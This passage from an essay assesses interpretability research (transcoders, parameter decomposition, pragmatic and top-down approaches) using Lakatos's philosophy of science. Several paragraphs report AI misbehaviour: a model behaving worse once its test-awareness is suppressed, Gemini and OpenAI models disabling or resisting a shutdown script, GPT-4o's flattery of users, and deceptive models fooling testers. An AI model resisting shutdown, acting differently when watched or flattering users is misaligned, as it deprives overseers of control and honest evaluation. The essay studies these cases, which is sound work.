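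I think the first case is right about transcoders and only partly right about single prompts. The move to transcoders came from the plan and led to confirmed predictions, so it was modestly progressive. Single-prompt graphs are not ad hoc₁ or ad hoc₂, because they make risky predictions and many have come true. But those predictions concern one model's behaviour in particular cases, and the restriction to single prompts came from an obstacle rather than from the positive heuristic. To that extent it is ad hoc₃. Later work could change this verdict by using the graphs to recover general connections. Turner, Wu and Batson's 2026 study of interference weights in a tiny language model suggests that researchers at Anthropic have postponed the problem rather than abandoned it.

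## Comparing the programme with its rivals

Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar data, and attribution graphs gave insight on only a minority of prompts. By Lakatos's rules, failures like these don't end a programme, just as the failure to find the planet Vulcan didn't end Newton's.

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, an excerpt from his long essay, sets three conditions for one theory to replace another:

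- The new theory predicts facts that the old theory made improbable or ruled out.
- It explains whatever the old theory explained correctly.
- Observation confirms some of its extra predictions.

Lakatos argues that if nobody has a better rival theory, a refutation shows only that the old theory's defenders have run out of ideas for rescuing it. The rival may have problems of its own, since new theories usually inherit some of the old anomalies. In the volume he edited with Musgrave, he adds that a young programme often grows on top of an older one that it contradicts. Copernican astronomy, for example, was first built on Aristotle's physics, and the two competed openly only later.

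Interpretability has three main alternatives to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Some researchers split a network's weights instead of its activations, a team at Google DeepMind judges methods by how useful they are, and some critics want to study networks from the top down. An alternative is a rival programme only if its supporters give up the hard core. The best candidate for that core was the claim that every important behaviour of a network has understandable parts that together explain it. Researchers who keep this claim but propose different parts are building a new protective belt.

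### Splitting weights into parts

Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the study of activations to watching a program's variables as it runs without ever reading its source code. In parameter decomposition, researchers look for parts of the weights themselves. The parts must meet three requirements:

- *Faithful:* they add up to the original weights.
- *Minimal:* as few of them as possible matter for any one input.
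- *Simple:* each involves as little computation as possible.

Without the last requirement, one could call the whole network a single part. That part would equal the original weights, and no input would require more than one part, but nobody would learn anything from the decomposition.

In the pentagon network from 2022, for example, the weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, with one column for each feature's direction. We can split W into five parts that sum to W, each keeping one column and replacing the others with zeros. When only feature 1 is active, we can delete the other four parts without changing the output. Splitting W into its two rows instead would give fewer parts in total. But if feature 1 points along the first axis, it needs only one row while each of the other four features needs both, so the average feature needs 1.8 parts instead of 1. Minimality therefore favours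 the columns, which match the features.

In both cases the parts are *rank-one* matrices, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. The method can handle superposition because it may use five or more parts, even though W can have at most two independent rows.

In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked why researchers should minimise the number of parts per input rather than the total number. Sharkey replied that they want both. Because training averages over many inputs, Sharkey expected it to favour parts that several inputs can share.

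### From toy networks to a language model

In the attribution-based version of 2025, researchers ran the network and used gradients to estimate each part's influence on the output. They then ran it again with only the most influential parts and trained those parts to reproduce the original output. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts needed a thousand times the memory. The method also required careful tuning, made the recovered weights too small, and could not reliably handle mechanisms spanning several layers.

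The stochastic version, from the same year, uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single matrix. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 numbers, such a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Small helper networks predict how far each part can be deleted on a given input, and researchers check the predictions by deleting random amounts of the parts predicted to be unneeded. On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, the method started with 20 parts, used one for each feature, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

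*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder and applied it to a language model. Suppose that one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a careless method might classify both as unneeded, although deleting either one alone changes the output by 5. With thousands of parts, random deletions can easily miss the combinations that change the output. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for the deletions that do the most damage and trains the parts to withstand them. Like the stochastic version, it aims to meet a fourth requirement, that the needed parts reproduce the output whichever of the other parts are kept.

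The language model has 67 million parameters and four blocks, and its residual stream is as wide as the smallest GPT-2's. The team decomposed all 24 weight matrices inside the blocks, but not the ones that turn tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with every part switched on and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the needed parts. The original model had reached those higher losses after only 8 to 12% of its training. OpenAI's researchers had earlier replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and reported a corresponding figure of 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues did about as well while replacing nearly the whole network, although the comparison is rough because the two models are very different.

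The parts withstood only a short search for damaging deletions. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when the team deleted all the weights. The researchers argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every possible attack. That is reasonable, but without an agreed pass mark, someone could use this argument to excuse almost any failure.

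### The faults it was meant to remove

Parameter decomposition grew out of dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders. Its clearest improvement over them concerns splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to replace one broad latent with many narrow ones.

A small example shows why the stricter test should prevent it. Suppose a matrix copies its two-number input unchanged. One part for each number is enough, but the input (0.6, 0.8) needs both. A method could use one part instead of two on this input by adding a third that copies only along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and marking the first two as unneeded. But the test can switch the first two back on, and with all three on, the output is (1.2, 1.6), twice what it should be. A transcoder doesn't face this test, because its narrow latents can stay inactive on each other's inputs.

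Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by varying the number of available parts from half to four times the number in their main experiment. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they had. The training objective didn't simply guarantee this stable count, because one of its terms penalises parts that many inputs need and so favours narrower parts. However, a stable count doesn't mean that two training runs would find the same parts, a test on which sparse autoencoders did badly.

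The results for other faults are more mixed:

| Fault in earlier methods | Result in the 67-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionaries split features | No sign of splitting |
| Graphs freeze attention | Readable parts in attention layers, most of them spread over several heads |
| Latents are hard to relate to the weights | Parts sum to the weights; researchers edited how the model predicts emoticons |
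| Error terms hide part of the computation | Needed parts alone still lose much of the model's performance |
| Units may not be the model's own | Parts withstand short adversarial searches but not long ones |
| Units have several meanings | Some parts still do two unrelated jobs |

The method adds most to attribution graphs in its account of attention. How much one word attends to another depends on a *query* from the first and a *key* from the second. In the attention layer that the team studied most closely, 15 parts produce queries and 48 produce keys, which gives 720 possible pairs. One query part responds to forms of the verb "to be", and one key part responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before them. A researcher could examine all 720 pairs, which is impossible with the millions of latents in a large transcoder.

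The parts with two jobs resemble the neurons Cammarata described, whose positive and negative activations mean different things. Such a part seems to do one job when its input reading is strongly positive and the other when it is strongly negative. Goodfire had also complained that sparse autoencoders do not explain why features have the geometry they do, but the 2026 paper does not list an explanation of geometry among its contributions.

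The paper compares VPD directly with transcoders. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers with each method's approximation and measured the loss. VPD did better for a given number of active units when both methods were trained in the usual way, however the researchers counted the units. But VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. The advantage disappeared when both were trained for the same objective, although the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they had not been trained for. VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored weakly important parts.

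### A new belt around the same core

Parameter decomposition keeps the hard core, so Shai was right that it belongs to the same programme. Bushnaq and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could separate it into working parts. Sharkey told Filan that the approach has many parallels with sparse autoencoders, above all the aim of describing a network with as few objects as possible. Rank-one parts also read and write along directions, so the older idea of linear representation survives in a modified form.

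Like other researchers in the programme, Sharkey doesn't treat the claim that a network has one true decomposition as part of the core. When asked about it, Sharkey was undecided, and suggested that the shortest and simplest description might just be the kind of explanation people prefer.

This change to the protective belt has begun well. Researchers predicted that the number of parts would level off, which nobody would expect of sparse autoencoders, and it did. The result earns only partial credit under Zahar's rule, because they designed the method with feature splitting in mind. The emoticon edit is better evidence in one respect, since nobody trained the parts to make edits possible, but it is a single demonstration. All the results so far come from a small model, whereas attribution graphs have worked on a commercial one.

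### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders copied activations. Its members later concluded that they had learned little from these scores. A perfect copy would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant. They learned more from practical tests, in which the autoencoders mostly disappointed them.

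They kept the tools for reading and changing activations, the habit of testing explanations by experiment, and sparse autoencoders as a way to find things that nobody had thought to look for. They also kept a modest view of networks, in which some readable structure produces the main behaviour and a long tail of messy rules produces the rest.

The team measures success with *proxy tasks*, tests on today's models that should indicate progress towards a larger safety goal. A proxy task can test understanding, as when researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers try to discover it. It can also be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. The team advises trying the simplest methods first and stopping to review open-ended research after about two weeks.

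Nanda's team takes its main example from work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no bad behaviour in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed. Lindsey's team suspected that it recognised the tests, so they subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from its activations. The model then behaved badly in about 8% of cases. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda's team admits that a year earlier it would have predicted the opposite.

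In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The investigators never needed to look inside the network. (Other researchers later found that some OpenAI models still resisted occasionally with the clearer instructions.)

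### Usefulness without a hard core

By the tests of core membership, the pragmatic approach has no hard core. The team largely stopped working on sparse autoencoders when they failed, and it explained the shutdown problem from written reasoning, without referring to internal parts. Its members say that their view of networks is not essential to the decision. They describe the new work as broader than mechanistic interpretability and say that the name doesn't matter.

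They hold most firmly to a rule about evidence, that researchers should test their insights on objective tasks. They are willing to replace any particular task, since people can learn to score well on it without making real progress. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to the explicit thought "I should lie now" would pass an easy test but miss a careful liar. The approach is thus a toolkit with strict quality control, so calling it progressive or degenerating makes little sense.

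Usefulness is also a different standard from truth. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth, but their success does not support ancient astronomy. Similarly, a steering vector that works is weak evidence for any theory of why it works.

But the pragmatic standard agrees with Lakatos's on one important point. Google DeepMind asks researchers to confirm their ideas with predictions that don't depend on interpretability's own concepts. Many of the 2024 autoencoder redesigns would have failed that test, and they were also the weakest changes by Lakatos's standard.

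The two standards differ most in how much patience they allow. On Lakatos's account, the mathematical difficulty of treating planets as solid balls instead of points delayed Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade. A strict two-week limit would have stopped Newton. The team does allow people to continue after a review, and accepts that some of the field should pursue undirected research. It is arguing about where one more researcher would do the most good, which Lakatos's method was never meant to decide. Lakatos remarks in Lakatos and Musgrave that setbacks lead many scientists to leave a programme for one that offers easier successes at the time. Some chemists left Prout's programme when progress was slow, and the programme still turned out well.

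### Two replies to the pragmatic turn

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal that Nanda's team had given up. A well-known circuit from 2022 explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

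The improvement is real but applies to a different kind of network. Gao's team trains new models to have few connections and expects, but has not shown, that the method can extend to existing ones. This revives a 2022 plan to train models that are easier to interpret, after Anthropic's first attempt failed. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. A commenter replied that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who accepts a less complete understanding is close to the pragmatic view.

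*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the other half answers questions using only that list. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition, so researchers could keep the method even if the idea of superposition turned out to be wrong. An assistant that predicted equally well without a readable list would be the start of a true rival, because it would account for behaviour without understandable parts.

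### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks has doubted the programme's core for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field wrongly assumes that networks work through specific processes a person can grasp. They regard networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists seldom explain a decision neuron by neuron.

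They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description captured the model, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same work. The omissions will tend to be the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

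Finally, they list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a decision. A 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. In 2021 other researchers reported that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have one clear meaning in one collection of texts and a different meaning in another. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find some of the components behind one task, and these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

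Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using this method to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

The argument about length is the strongest of these. The number of neurons that large models need per token supports it, and so do the unstable rare latents of sparse autoencoders. But it counts only against a short explanation of a whole model. Individual behaviours might each have a one-page explanation even if the complete set of explanations were extremely long.

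The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks, because forecasters also explain the whole by its parts. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and water move between them, instead of tracking molecules. The example shows that the scale of the parts matters. Interpretability researchers accept this and have acted on it whenever they changed their unit of analysis.

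The record is also selective. Saliency maps show which parts of an input matter and do not divide a network into mechanisms, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a network can be decomposed. The article calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" but doesn't discuss Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had appeared about two months earlier. In that work, researchers replaced a model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California", and the model answered "Sacramento".

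### Potts and Amodei

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered sceptics in general, including some who hold that the best networks can't be interpreted because complexity and explanation conflict. Potts replied that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. Full access to a network is a great advantage in experiments. But a deterministic system can still be too complicated to explain briefly, so this reply doesn't answer the argument about length.

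Others say that interpretability has not improved AI, but Potts listed improvements that came from studying how networks work, including better designs for language models after the discovery of induction heads. This last example supports the mechanistic programme, because researchers found induction heads by analysing the internal parts of transformers. Potts also counts informal study of models' behaviour as interpretability, and some of the other improvements came from that. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept those improvements without changing their minds.

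Potts conceded that interpretability had no success story in safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, no one had used a circuit or a feature for either step. If personally responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. The test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published about seven weeks later, comes close to such a success, but Google DeepMind describes it as using a model's internals for control rather than understanding.

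Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent case for continuing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), to which Hendrycks and Hiscott were partly responding. He argued that behavioural tests are least reliable where they matter most, because a deceptive model would also deceive its testers. He expected an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses a model's problems, within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. As evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

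That exercise is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tools were necessary. Amodei's figures also suggest that the work is far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might have a billion or more, which would make the list at most 3% complete. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but can't follow thoughts neuron by neuron, so the MRI comparison suits their own approach better. They are right about the comparison, but they don't address Amodei's argument about deception. That argument gives a reason to look inside models at *some* level, and they agree with that.

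### The approaches side by side

| | Hard core | Confirmed new predictions | Practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, transcoders and graphs | Keeps it | Effects of latents, including Sacramento, rhymes and journal dates | Useful for discovery; simple methods usually win at detection and steering |
| Parameter decomposition | Keeps it | The number of parts levels off | One edit, to emoticons |
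| Pragmatic approach | Doesn't need one | Hiding signs of a test brings back bad behaviour | The best record, often with simple methods |
| Top-down approach | Rejects it | None that clearly contradicts the main programme | Reported gains in honesty and resistance to attack |

Researchers have tested only a few of these approaches directly against each other. Parameter decomposition and transcoders performed about equally well on a small model when they had the same training objective. On practical tasks, linear probes and simple steering have mostly beaten sparse autoencoders. There seems to be no published test of parameter decomposition against probes or steering, and none of representation engineering against attribution graphs on the same problem.

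The practical results favour methods that treat a concept as one pattern across many neurons, which is how Hendrycks and Hiscott think people should study networks. However, a reader of their article pointed out that representation engineering depends on concepts being linear and easy to extract. The steering vectors in the pragmatic work depend on a similar assumption. Both approaches therefore keep a central idea of the programme's positive heuristic without its hard core, and their successes are stronger evidence for linear representation than against decomposability.

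Only the top-down approach could replace the programme in Lakatos's sense, because only its supporters reject the core and offer another account of how networks should be explained. They would still have to meet his second condition by explaining the programme's successes. Some would be easy to explain, since a group of "Texas" latents is also a pattern across many neurons. The result for a citation to the journal *Polymer* would be harder. Swapping one addition latent for another changed the citation's year from 1995 to 1998, which a general pattern for "arithmetic" or "dates" would not lead anyone to expect.
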